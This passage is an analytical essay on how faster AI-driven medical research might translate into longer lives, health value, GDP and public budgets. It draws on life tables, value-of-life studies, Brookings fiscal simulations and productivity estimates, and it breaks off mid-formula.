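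In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibody drugs, in favour of methods such as computer models and lab-grown human cells. In June it announced vouchers intended to cut the review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two. Saving ten months would make a 13-year process only 7% faster.

Replacing animal tests could matter more if the new methods predict human results better. The main benefit would then be fewer failures in Phases 2 and 3, rather than the months companies save by skipping animal tests.

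The rules that most affect the ceiling are those that set the evidence needed to show that a drug works: how many Phase 3 trials a company must run, how long it must follow patients, and when it can rely on a surrogate endpoint. Looser rules would bring good drugs to patients sooner but also let through more that don't work. Regulators could limit that harm by continuing to follow patients after approving a drug on early evidence, and withdrawing the drug if the benefit fails to appear. A health estimate that assumes faster approval on weaker evidence should therefore also assume a smaller average benefit per approved drug.

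## Converting new treatments into longer, healthier lives

At current death rates, about a quarter of Japanese men will die of cancer, but a complete cure would raise male life expectancy by only about three years. Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if they faced today's death rates throughout their lives. For Japanese men it was 81.09 years in 2024, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*.

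The gain is small because of competing risks. A man saved from cancer can still die of a stroke, pneumonia or anything else. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare calculates that the average man would live 3.11 years longer without cancer. All of that gain comes from the 26% of men who would have died of cancer, who would live about 12 years longer on average.

Curing several diseases together adds more years of life than curing each one separately would add in total. For Japanese men, curing heart disease alone adds 1.37 years and curing stroke alone adds 0.64. With the gain from curing cancer alone, these sum to 5.12 years. Curing all three together adds 5.90, because a man saved from cancer no longer loses some of his extra years to a heart attack. Benjamin Jones compares health to an economy with bottlenecks, because people need many organs to work and the failure of any one can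 kill them.

### A rule for the years gained

Adult death rates rise by about 9% with each year of age. If medicine cuts the death rate at every age by a fraction q, each person has the death rate that someone younger has today. The difference in age, and so the approximate gain in life expectancy, is

years gained ≈ ln(1/(1 − q)) / 0.09

| Cut in death rates at every age | Years gained |
|---|---|
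| 10% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 7.7 |
| 75% | 15.4 |
| 90% | 25.6 |
| 99.8% | 69 |

We can estimate the effect of curing a disease by setting q to the share of deaths it causes. When cures remove equal shares of the original deaths, each adds more to life expectancy than the last. Removing the first quarter of the original deaths adds 3.2 years, the second 4.5 and the third 7.7.

Demographers use a related measure, life table entropy, which Keyfitz proposed to describe how a proportional change in death rates affects life expectancy. According to *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)*, entropy is 1 when death rates are the same at every age and 0 when everyone dies at the same age. When it is 1, cutting death rates by 1% lengthens life by about 1%. On the rule above, the same cut lengthens an 80-year life by only 0.14%, because so many deaths already fall within a few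 decades in old age.

We can check the rule against official life tables with one cause of death removed. The Korean figures come from the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

| Cause removed | Share of deaths | Rule | Life table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, Japanese men | 25.6% | 3.3 years | 3.1 years |
| Cancer, Japanese women | 19.1% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, Korea | 19.5% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Heart disease, Japanese men | 13.7% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
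| Heart disease, Japanese women | 14.8% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Heart disease, Korea | 10.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Old age, Japanese women | 20.8% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Suicide, Japanese men | 1.7% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke, Japanese men | 45.4% | 6.7 | 5.9 |

The rule works best for causes that account for a similar share of deaths at every age. It underestimates the gain from preventing suicide, which kills many young people, and overestimates the gain from preventing deaths that doctors attribute to old age.

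The 9% is also too low for Japan. Adnkronos' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* (2026) reports that at current death rates, 76.0% of Japanese men and 88.1% of women will reach 75, and 26.7% of men and 50.8% of women will reach 90. These figures imply that death rates rise by about 11% with each year of age. With 0.11, the formula gives a gain from curing all three major diseases of 5.5 years for men and 4.7 for women, compared with 5.9 and 4.9 in the life table.

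People saved from one disease are often frailer than everyone else, but both the rule and the life tables assume they are not. For example, a smoker who survives lung cancer has an above-average risk of heart disease. The true gain is therefore probably somewhat smaller.

### Whether lifespan could double

Amodei suggests that a century of biological progress in a decade could double the human lifespan to 150. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. At Davos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he argued that if doubling lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, and AI can do a century's work in biology in five to ten, then AI could double lifespan in that time.

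The premise that a century of ordinary progress would double lifespan again is doubtful. The first doubling added 35 years, but a second would have to add 75. If the next century added another 35 years, life expectancy would reach 110, not 150.

The earlier gains also came largely from saving children. Suppose a fifth of children die in infancy and everyone else lives to 65 on average. Life expectancy is then 52, and preventing the infant deaths raises it by 13 years even if no adult lives longer. A country that has prevented these deaths can't repeat the gain. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different methods from preventing childhood deaths, but he expects science to find a way to continue the trend.

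By the rule, death rates would have to be about 99.8% lower at every age for people to live 150 years on average. A 110-year-old would have to be no more likely to die within a year than a 40-year-old is today. Curing cancer, heart disease and stroke would not reduce death rates nearly that much, because more than half of deaths in Japan have other causes.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* tests more directly what faster progress could do. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year between 1900 and 1938. Forecasts for people born between 1939 and 2000 put the increase 37% to 52% lower, mainly because few deaths at young ages are left to prevent. Doubling the future improvement in death rates raises one forecast from 0.2 to only 0.32 years per birth year, partly because many of these people will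 have lived much of their lives before the improvements arrive.

### The evidence for a limit

The best-known sceptic is the population researcher Jay Olshansky, who wrote *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*. In 1990 he and his colleagues calculated that curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, curing heart disease would add about 4.5, and curing all fatal diseases would raise it to about 90. They expected it to level off at around 85 unless medicine could slow ageing itself.

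In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), Olshansky and three co-authors returned to the question, studying the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an account of the paper, reports that on average only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100. Even in Hong Kong the figures were 12.8% and 4.4%.

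According to the same account, raising male life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates, which fits the rule. Raising female life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, about twice what the Japanese life table implies. The 20.3% figure needs checking before anyone uses it in a forecast.

Steven Austad, who studies ageing at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, accepts the paper as a convincing description of the recent past, but he expects to win a bet he made with Olshansky in 2000 that someone alive at the time would reach 150. Both men agree that this would take a breakthrough in slowing ageing. Another researcher, Aubrey de Grey, objects that the paper gives no grounds for calling such a breakthrough implausible.

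De Grey's objection is fair because past death rates can't show whether an untried kind of treatment will work. But they show that a forecast of very long lives must rest on evidence about ageing treatments rather than on past gains from treating diseases. Olshansky himself argues for more research on ageing, and he acknowledges in his paper that advances could push life expectancy past the limits it describes.

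### How slowing ageing differs from curing diseases

Curing a disease removes one cause of death, but the risk of dying from the others still rises by 9% with each year of age. Slowing ageing would make the risk from all causes rise more slowly.

Suppose people aged at half today's speed from the age of 30, so that death rates rose by 4.5% a year instead of 9%. Life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 116. Slowing ageing by a tenth would add about four years, more than curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths. To reach 150, people would have to age at slightly less than a third of today's speed.

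These gains depend on starting young. A 60-year-old who began ageing at half speed would gain about 11 years. Even if an excellent treatment arrived within a decade, most people alive today would gain much less than those who could take it from early adulthood.

So far, the evidence for much longer lives comes from animals. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. A 25% to 50% gain in average human lifespan would raise it from 80 years to between 100 and 120. The turtles show that long lives are biologically possible, but not that a drug could make people live that long.

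Researchers would also struggle to recognise success. As Amodei says, scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade without knowing it, because the people they treated would still be alive. He thinks researchers may most need a reliable surrogate measure of ageing.

### What medicines have added so far

US life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) divided this gain among its causes. They calculated how much life expectancy had changed because of each cause of death, then used published models and other evidence to explain the twelve largest changes.

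| Source of the gain | Share | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, including less smoking and safer cars | 44% | 1.5 |
| Medicines | 35% | 1.2 |
| Other medical care | 13% | 0.4 |
| Other or unknown | −7% | −0.2 |

(The remaining 15% came from causes of death that they did not examine in detail.)

Buxbaum and colleagues credit medicines with a net 35% of the gain in life expectancy. Medicines contributed 44%, but the researchers also counted drug overdoses under medicines, which subtracted 9 percentage points. If one instead blames overdoses on poor regulation and counts them under public health, the share for medicines rises to 44% and the share for public health falls from 44% to 35%. The attribution is rough in other ways too, and for HIV it depends on a survey of 16 doctors. All four researchers had funding from the drug industry's trade association.

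In their 2006 review *The Determinants of Mortality*, Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney describe how, over the long run, the main cause of falling mortality shifted from better nutrition to public health measures such as clean water, and then to vaccines, antibiotics and intensive medical care. They see scientific knowledge as the common source of these gains. Research can therefore save lives without producing a drug. In the 1990s, for example, campaigns to stop parents putting babies to sleep on their stomachs greatly reduced sudden infant deaths.

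Medicines added 1.2 years to American life expectancy between 1990 and 2015, or about half a year per decade. As a simple estimate, if AI doubled the number of equally useful new medicines arriving each year, and patients took them up at the same rate, life expectancy would rise by roughly an extra half-year per decade once those medicines were in use. Ten times as many would add about four extra years per decade. Even a century of progress from all sources at the 1990–2015 pace would add only 13 years.

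But the number of approvals is a poor guide to the benefit. Medicines for coronary heart disease alone added about 0.9 years to life expectancy, mainly by lowering blood pressure and cholesterol. One more drug as useful as statins, which lower cholesterol, could matter more than dozens of cancer drugs that each extend a few patients' lives by months. Much of the gain also came from wider use of existing drugs. Statins became available in the late 1980s and spread over the next decade, so the benefits of faster research could keep growing long after a drug is approved.

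Medical research may also need to speed up just to keep producing health gains at the past rate. In Bloom and colleagues' data on cancer, the years of life saved per published trial halved every seven or eight years between 1985 and 2006. At that rate, doubling research speed would offset less than a decade of decline. But 1985 was close to the peak, and measuring from 1975 would give a slower decline. Counting trials also doesn't account for differences in their size and quality.

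### From approval to patients

Amodei argues that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. The history of HIV treatment in the United States supports this claim. HIV deaths peaked in the mid-1990s, and 71% of the decline from that peak to 2015 came in 1996 and 1997, when effective drug combinations first became widely available.

Poorer countries waited a long time for the same drugs. A decade later, most people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them still went without, although generic versions had by then cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars. AI could lower the cost of finding a drug without changing the price a company charges while the drug is under patent.

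Even in rich countries, many patients don't get treatments that work. Buxbaum and colleagues describe substantial underuse of valuable care in the United States and think life expectancy would have risen further with wider insurance coverage and lower charges to patients. People with high blood pressure also have to keep taking tablets for years, often without feeling any benefit.

A health estimate should multiply a drug's effect in trials by the share of patients who get it and the share of those who keep taking it. Suppose a drug would prevent 10% of all deaths and add 1.2 years to life expectancy if everyone who needed it took it. If only 60% could get it and 60% of those kept taking it, it would prevent 3.6% of deaths and add 0.4 years. Trials already include some patients who stop taking the drug, so the estimate should adjust only for the additional patients who stop in ordinary use.

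Rich people live much longer than poor people even within one country. In 2014 the richest 1% of Americans lived longer than the poorest 1% by 10 years for women and almost 15 for men. Access to medicines explains only part of this gap, because poorer people also smoke more and illness reduces income. Still, the gap for men is larger than the gain in life expectancy from halving death rates at every age.

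The gap in life expectancy between countries can narrow without new discoveries. From 1990 to 2023, life expectancy rose from 58.6 to 71.2 years in South Asia and from 77.5 to 84.1 in the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kyung Hee University Professor Donggeon Yeon's Team Publishes Asia Life Expectancy Study*. The difference shrank from about 19 years to 13. For countries still catching up, wider use of existing treatments could add more years in the next decade than faster research.

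### Years in good health

People can live longer without gaining healthy years. Asia Business Daily's *Life Expectancy for Newborns Last Year Reaches 83.7 Years* (2025) reports that a baby born in South Korea in 2024 can expect to live 83.7 years, but that expected years in good health have fallen slightly.

Olshansky warns that treating one disease at a time will leave more survivors frail and disabled. Blagosklonny (2021) argues similarly in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, although he rejects a fixed limit on human lifespan. He writes that treating single diseases keeps ill people alive for longer, whereas slowing ageing in animals postpones their diseases and so extends their lives.

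The same mathematics shows how large the difference could be. The table assumes that good health ends at 70, or at the equivalent of 70 if people age more slowly. It ignores deaths before 30.

| | Life expectancy | Years in good health | Years in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's death rates | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| All death rates halved | 88 | 69 | 19 |
| Ageing at half speed from age 30 | 116 | 102 | 14 |

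Halving death rates alone adds seven years in poor health and only one in good health. This understates the benefit of most medicines, because many prevent disability as well as death. A blood pressure drug that prevents a fatal stroke in one patient may prevent a disabling one in another. Buxbaum and colleagues cite data suggesting that disability and death rates moved together between 1990 and 2015.

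Some valuable treatments don't lengthen life. Buxbaum and colleagues note that mental illness and poor eyesight were among the conditions most responsible for the fall in disability in that period. If depression reduces the quality of each year of a patient's life by 30%, a treatment that restores full health for ten years adds three quality-adjusted life-years. Life expectancy would not change, so an estimate based on deaths alone would miss the whole benefit.

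## Valuing the health gain and tracing its effect on GDP

Economists put a money value on extra years of life by studying how much people pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. This lets us add a health gain to an income gain. Whether better health also raises GDP is a separate question.

### From risky jobs to the value of a life-year

*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives the basic calculation. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job with a 1-in-10,000 higher annual risk of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $5 million in extra pay. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total the workers accept for small individual risks, not an amount any of them agreed to die for.

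To value a life-year, one spreads this sum over the years a person has left. For each year, Murphy and Topel count income, including the value of free time, and the enjoyment people get from consumption beyond what they pay for it. They chose their numbers so that a statistical life was worth $6.3 million on average between the ages of 25 and 55, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used at the time. They estimate that a life-year is worth most around age 50, at more than $350,000, and less than half as much by age 80.

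The enjoyment part is hard to estimate. For a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000, Murphy and Topel's estimates of the value of a year of life range from $169,000 to $731,000, depending on their assumptions. Two of the earlier studies they cite used only $25,000.

The value of a life-year also depends on income. Murphy and Topel calculate that it rises by at least 1.33% for each 1% rise in income, so someone with half the income would value a life-year at most about 40% as much. Using these values would make a malaria vaccine for poor countries look far less valuable than a heart drug for rich ones. An analyst can avoid this by using one average value for everyone, but that average doesn't measure what each person would pay.

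Age raises a similar problem. Many estimates value saving a 60-year-old the same as saving a 40-year-old. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a person's remaining life falls from $7 million at about 30 to $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. Most new medicines help older people, so adjusting for age can change an estimate severalfold.

Finally, wage studies cover people of working age, and those who take dangerous jobs may fear death less than others or may not know the risk. The price people put on a tiny risk of death also may not predict what they would pay for ten more years of life. Murphy and Topel cite government advisers who knew of no published study showing that sick or disabled people would pay less for a longer life.

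### What past gains were worth

Murphy and Topel value the fall in US death rates between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion, counting both the population in 2000 and future generations. Health spending rose over the same period by the equivalent of $35 trillion, which leaves a net gain of about $61 trillion. They don't know how much of the gain came from that spending, since less smoking and cleaner air also helped.

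The gain was very uneven. The extra spending exceeded the value of the extra years for women over 65, and in the 1990s for women of every age group except newborns. But these figures leave out improvements in the quality of life. Murphy and Topel roughly estimate that these improvements could be worth about twice as much as the extra years, which might well turn the losses into gains.

By these estimates, a 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, so an extra $100 billion for research and treatment would break even if it had a one-in-five chance of achieving that cut and otherwise achieved nothing. Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable because of competing risks: people who avoid dying from one disease can live to benefit from advances against another. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in death rates from 1970 to 2000 raised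 the value of further reductions by 18%.

### The value of slower ageing

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, built on this model to compare longer life, better health and slower ageing, which brings both. They used a higher value of a statistical life, $11.5 million. The table shows what an American would pay for one extra year of each kind.

| One extra year of | At age 40 | At age 60 |
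|---|---|---|
| Life, with health declining as it does now | $199,000 | $258,000 |
| Life, through slower ageing | $334,000 | $379,000 |
| Good health, with no change in length of life | $430,000 | $537,000 |

A year of good health is worth about twice as much as a year of life with declining health. This matters for treatments that cut death rates without postponing disability, because most of the extra life they provide is spent in poor health.

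Scott and colleagues value one extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing at $37.6 trillion, and ten extra years at $367 trillion, summed over the whole population and future births. The total grows almost in proportion to the years gained, even though each person values the tenth year less than the first, because slower ageing also makes the population larger and older, and older people value further improvements more.

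Murphy and Topel value a 10% cut in all death rates at $18.5 trillion. Such a cut adds about 1.2 years to life expectancy, so they value each added year at roughly $16 trillion, less than half of Scott and colleagues' figure. Scott and colleagues use a higher value of a statistical life, which explains most of the difference.

Other models give much smaller totals. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* cites an earlier estimate of only $7.1 trillion over 50 years for making death rates rise 20% more slowly with age. The gap between this and the $367 trillion estimate is at least fivefold. The paper describes it as 270-fold because it treats the $367 trillion as the benefit over ten calendar years, when it is the value of ten extra years of life. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures are sensitive to the model's settings while their ranking of treatments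 is not, so the ranking is safer to use.

### Adding health to income

Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption and length of life in a single measure of welfare. Leaving out their smaller adjustments for leisure and inequality, the rule for a country like the United States is

log gain in welfare ≈ log gain in consumption + 5 × proportional gain in life expectancy

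The result is a change in full income, which is income plus the money value of changes in health and length of life. (Murphy and Topel use the same term for income plus the value of free time.)

The 5 comes from the value of a statistical life. Jones and Klenow assumed that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million in 2007 prices. Spread over about 40 years, that values each year of life at $150,000, about five times the average American's annual consumption, which was then a little over $30,000.

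Suppose life expectancy rises from 78 to 80. The proportional gain is 2/78, or 2.6%, and five times that is about 13%, so the two extra years are worth as much as a lifelong 13% rise in consumption. Doubling the flow of useful new medicines might add roughly half a year of life per decade, which is worth about 3%.

Two other estimates are close to this. Murphy and Topel's preferred value for the man earning $60,000 is $373,000 a year, or 6.2 times his income, which would raise the 13% to 16%. Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, value an extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing at 4% to 5% of GDP a year in a range of countries. The rule gives 6.4% of consumption, or a little over 4% of GDP if consumption is two-thirds of GDP. The agreement is limited support for the rule because all these models start from similar evidence on risk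 and pay.

The 5 in the rule applies to American levels of consumption. In Jones and Klenow's formula, it falls to 2.7 for a country that consumes a tenth as much per person. The rule also breaks down for very large gains, so it is best used for gains of a few years. It would value a doubling of lifespan as much as a nearly 150-fold increase in consumption. That assumes people value a year at age 140 as much as one at 40, and unlike the other models, it doesn't discount distant years.

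### Why richer societies spend more on health

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007) argue that health care grew from about 5% of US GDP in 1950 to 15% in 2000 because people want to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they get richer. Each additional purchase adds less to someone's life, as a third car adds less than the second did, but an extra year lets them enjoy everything they already have for longer.

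A common formula for the satisfaction from a year's consumption c is b − 1/c, where b is a constant. If consumption starts at 1 and a life-year is worth 5 years' consumption, b equals 6. If consumption then doubles, a life-year becomes worth 11 years' consumption at the new level, so its money value rises 4.4-fold. With preferences like these, Hall and Jones calculated that the best share of spending to devote to health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

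A rise in health care's share of GDP isn't proof that the spending is worthwhile. Murphy and Topel point out that insurance encourages people to use care that costs more than it is worth, because somebody else pays most of the bill. The Baumol effect would also raise the share if productivity grew more slowly in hospitals than elsewhere.

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to technologies, which can save lives or endanger them. If the value of life rises faster than consumption, a rich society may want to move researchers from making more goods to making life safer, and to reject some profitable but dangerous technologies. Consumption would then grow more slowly than it could, and in some versions of his model the best rate of growth falls to zero. If a society used AI in this way, its GDP figures might be disappointing because it had chosen safety over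 faster growth.

### More workers or more pensioners

Longer lives can lower GDP per person. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80, with the same number of births every year. Workers then make up 56% of the population. If people live to 82 but still retire at 65, the share falls to 55%. Total GDP stays the same, but GDP per person drops by 2.4%.

Retiring about 13 months later would offset the 2.4% fall in income, and retiring two years later would raise GDP per person by 1.9%. Better health makes longer careers possible, though pension rules and employers also affect when people stop working. By the full-income rule, people gain even if nobody works longer. The two extra years of life are worth 12.5% of consumption, so people are still about 10% better off after the fall in income.

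The effect is different when medicine saves children and young adults, because they will enlarge the workforce and have children of their own. If the workforce grows by 10% while machines, buildings and land stay the same, total output rises by only about 6.6% (assuming capital's share of income is a third), so output per worker falls by 3%. New investment can restore the amount of machinery per worker, but not the amount of land.

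In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the worldwide spread of penicillin, new vaccines and the insecticide DDT from the 1940s. Countries that had been losing the most people to the diseases concerned stood to gain the most, regardless of how their economies were doing. Acemoglu and Johnson used these differences between countries to separate the effect of health from other causes of growth. They found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7% to 2%. Total GDP rose much less, and they found no evidence that income per person grew faster.

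David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink (2014) disputed the result in *Disease and Development Revisited*. The countries that gained the most years of life expectancy had started with the worst health, and poor initial health may itself have slowed their later growth. When they allowed for this, using the same data, the evidence against a benefit from better health disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson replied that they still found no positive effect when they allowed for initial health in other ways. Initial health and later gains are so closely related in these data that the argument may never be settled.

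Quamrul Ashraf, Ashley Lester and David Weil (2008) avoided this problem in *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* They simulated a developing country, using separate estimates of how health affects schooling, work, population and the capital and land available to each person. In the simulation, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 lowered income per person for about the first 30 years but eventually raised it by about 15%, as much as seven years of growth at 2% would.

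These studies are a poor guide to what AI might do in a rich country, where families are small and new medicines mainly help people past middle age. Retirement age would matter much more there than a shortage of land. But none of the studies supports adding a large income gain to the value of longer life. The simple population suggests that two extra years of life would change GDP per person by between about −2% and +2%, with zero as a reasonable central value.

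### Pensions, health care and public budgets

Governments pay much of the cost of old age, so longer lives can increase their deficits even when the benefits far exceed the cost. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), a Brookings Institution paper, simulated how AI might affect the US federal budget up to 2044. In its simulations, death rates fall by 2% or 3% a year, compared with 0.74% in official projections. The simulations also vary how fast prices and the use of care grow in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

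The table gives the results of the revised version of *The Fiscal Frontier*, which leaves out any effect of AI on productivity and tax revenue.

| Annual fall in death rates | Growth in use of care per person | Growth in health care prices | Change in 2044 deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Unchanged | Unchanged | +0.9% of GDP |
| 2% | 0.5 points slower | 0.5 points slower | −0.3% |
| 3% | 1 point slower | 1 point slower | −0.8% |
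| 3% | 1 point faster | 1 point slower | +1.6% |

(The paper's description of the second scenario has use and prices rising slightly faster, but its parameters and its results fit a slowdown.)

The last two scenarios differ only in whether older people use more health care or less, which changes the deficit by 2.4% of GDP. Longer life has a smaller effect. When death rates fall by 3% a year, the United States has 82 million people over 65 in 2044 instead of 73 million. The original version also counted extra tax revenue from a productivity boom like that of the 1990s. Its results ranged from increasing the deficit by 1% of GDP to reducing it by 1.5% of GDP.

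In the first scenario, death rates after 20 years would be about 23% lower than in the official projection, which adds roughly 2.8 years to life expectancy. By the full-income rule, that is worth about 18% of consumption, or 12% of GDP. The extra deficit is much smaller, at 0.9% of GDP, but the government can't tax the benefit because people receive it as extra years of life.

A government also cannot count on better health to save money. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* points out that many health interventions may be worth their cost without reducing total spending.

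A newer Brookings paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), gives more weight to productivity. It estimates that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but warns that five side effects could offset more than half of the improvement. These are fewer people in work, a shift from wages to more lightly taxed profits, higher interest rates, more defence spending and longer lives. In a highly disruptive scenario, longer lives would mean 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, according to *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026).

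The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, expects a much smaller boom. It thinks AI will make US output 1% higher by 2036, according to Fortune (2026).

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that if TFP in private business grew half a percentage point a year faster than in those official projections, federal debt after 30 years would be lower by 39% of GDP. About 30 of the 39 points come from spending that fails to keep up with GDP, and only 2 from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. For example, Social Security, the federal pension programme, raises existing pensions in line with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let pensioners fall so far behind workers. Their scenarios also leave out longer lives, so the 39 points are probably too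 optimistic for a future in which AI transforms medicine.

Reason (2026) suggests that longer lives could determine whether AI helps or harms Social Security. Higher wages eventually raise pensions, while job losses reduce both contributions and future pensions. If these effects roughly cancel out, the outcome depends mostly on how long people collect their pensions.

Some economists expect AI to widen the deficit even without longer lives. Debt Dispatch's *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Would Worsen the Fiscal Outlook, Without Health Care Reform* describes a model by Mark Warshawsky of the American Enterprise Institute, in which health costs rise because labour is scarce in an ageing economy. An article in the Washington Examiner explains how higher productivity makes this worse. People with higher incomes want more health care, which an inefficient health sector can provide only at higher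 prices. Higher productivity also raises interest rates, and so the cost of the federal debt. The extra spending on health care and interest exceeds the extra tax revenue. Much of the disagreement with the Brookings papers is therefore about whether AI will make hospitals more productive. If it does, the budget gains from both higher revenue and cheaper care.

### What GDP records when health improves

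GDP includes some effects of better health and leaves out the most valuable ones.

| Change | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Patients buy a new treatment | Counts as output |
| People take fewer sick days or retire later | Raises output |
| Patients no longer need an operation | Lowers spending on hospitals, though people may spend the money on something else |
| The government pays pensions for longer | None directly, because a pension only moves money between people |
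| Retired people live longer or in less pain | None, apart from what they buy |

A cheap cure can add less to GDP than an expensive treatment that patients need for life. If a $1,000 course of tablets replaces care that costs $20,000 a year, measured health spending falls even though the patients are much better off.

Murphy and Topel add the value of newly gained years of life to US GDP per person to show how much the omission can matter. Their figures are annual averages in 2004 dollars.

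| Decade | GDP per person | Value of added life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | $20,343 | $2,381 | $22,724 |
| 1970s | $25,342 | $12,839 | $38,181 |
| 1980s | $28,381 | $7,305 | $35,685 |
| 1990s | $32,057 | $8,240 | $40,297 |

From the 1960s to the 1970s, GDP per person rose by 25%, but the total rose by 68%, because death rates fell much faster in the 1970s. Progress against heart disease accounted for about a third of the years of life gained in that decade. In the 1980s, GDP per person rose by another 12%, while the total fell by 7% because death rates fell more slowly.

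## Setting bounds on the combined gain

For small improvements, economists can skip most of the modelling. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a productivity gain in some tasks raises total output by the gain multiplied by those tasks' share of costs. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% more productive, output rises by 0.2%. Hulten's theorem doesn't require an estimate of σ, because a small change barely alters how an economy divides its spending. It assumes that markets are efficient and that doubling every input doubles output.

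### Two estimates from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate how much AI will add to TFP over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
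|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first row accounts for nearly half of the gap in proportional terms. The 20% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably, and the 60% comes from one comparing AI's abilities with those that jobs require.

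The 23% comes from research on computer vision and is the share of suitable tasks for which AI was worth its cost at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. The share rises to about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

Both calculations treat a rise in workers' productivity as an equal fall in costs, but a worker who becomes 40% more productive costs 29% less per unit of work. The correct figure under the theorem is the natural logarithm of 1.4, or 34%, which would reduce the higher estimate from 6.8% to 5.8%. A bigger problem is that the inputs come from studies published by early 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own.

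Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from past technology booms. Productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points a year when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and US productivity growth rose by 0.8 points in the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. Growth then fell below its earlier rate in both places. Each boom lasted about twelve years, so the extra growth added up to roughly 17% in Europe and 10% in the US, though it is generous to credit all of it to one technology.

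The theorem stays fairly accurate even for large changes. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it gives a TFP gain of 14.4% by 2030, compared with 13.4% from their full model. Disagreements about the inputs matter far more than this approximation error. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which estimates of AI's effect on labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, and most of the studies use this kind of accounting.

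### Why these estimates do not bound the research gain

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% excludes any effect of AI on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for dismissing this effect in a single sentence when it could be the most important one. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8% excludes it too, and they say their figure may be a lower bound for that reason, though weak competition among AI companies could reduce the gain. So neither estimate is an upper limit on the possible gain from faster research.

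The theorem underestimates the gain when applied to research itself. R&D is about 3% of GDP, so under the theorem, doubling its productivity should raise output by about 2%. But with β = 3, doubling research speed raises TFP by 8% after ten years and 26% eventually. The theorem's estimate is too low because ideas violate its assumptions. Once somebody has designed a better battery, every factory can use the design without paying for the research again, and much of the benefit goes to people who never funded the laboratory.

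Aghion and Bunel expect AI's effect on research to raise growth permanently. That requires a β of zero, or research effort that keeps accelerating.

### Ceilings on unlimited improvement

When some tasks improve without limit, their cost share s and the elasticity of substitution σ set a ceiling on output. Jones and Tonetti show that if nothing else changes, output can rise at most by the factor

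(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

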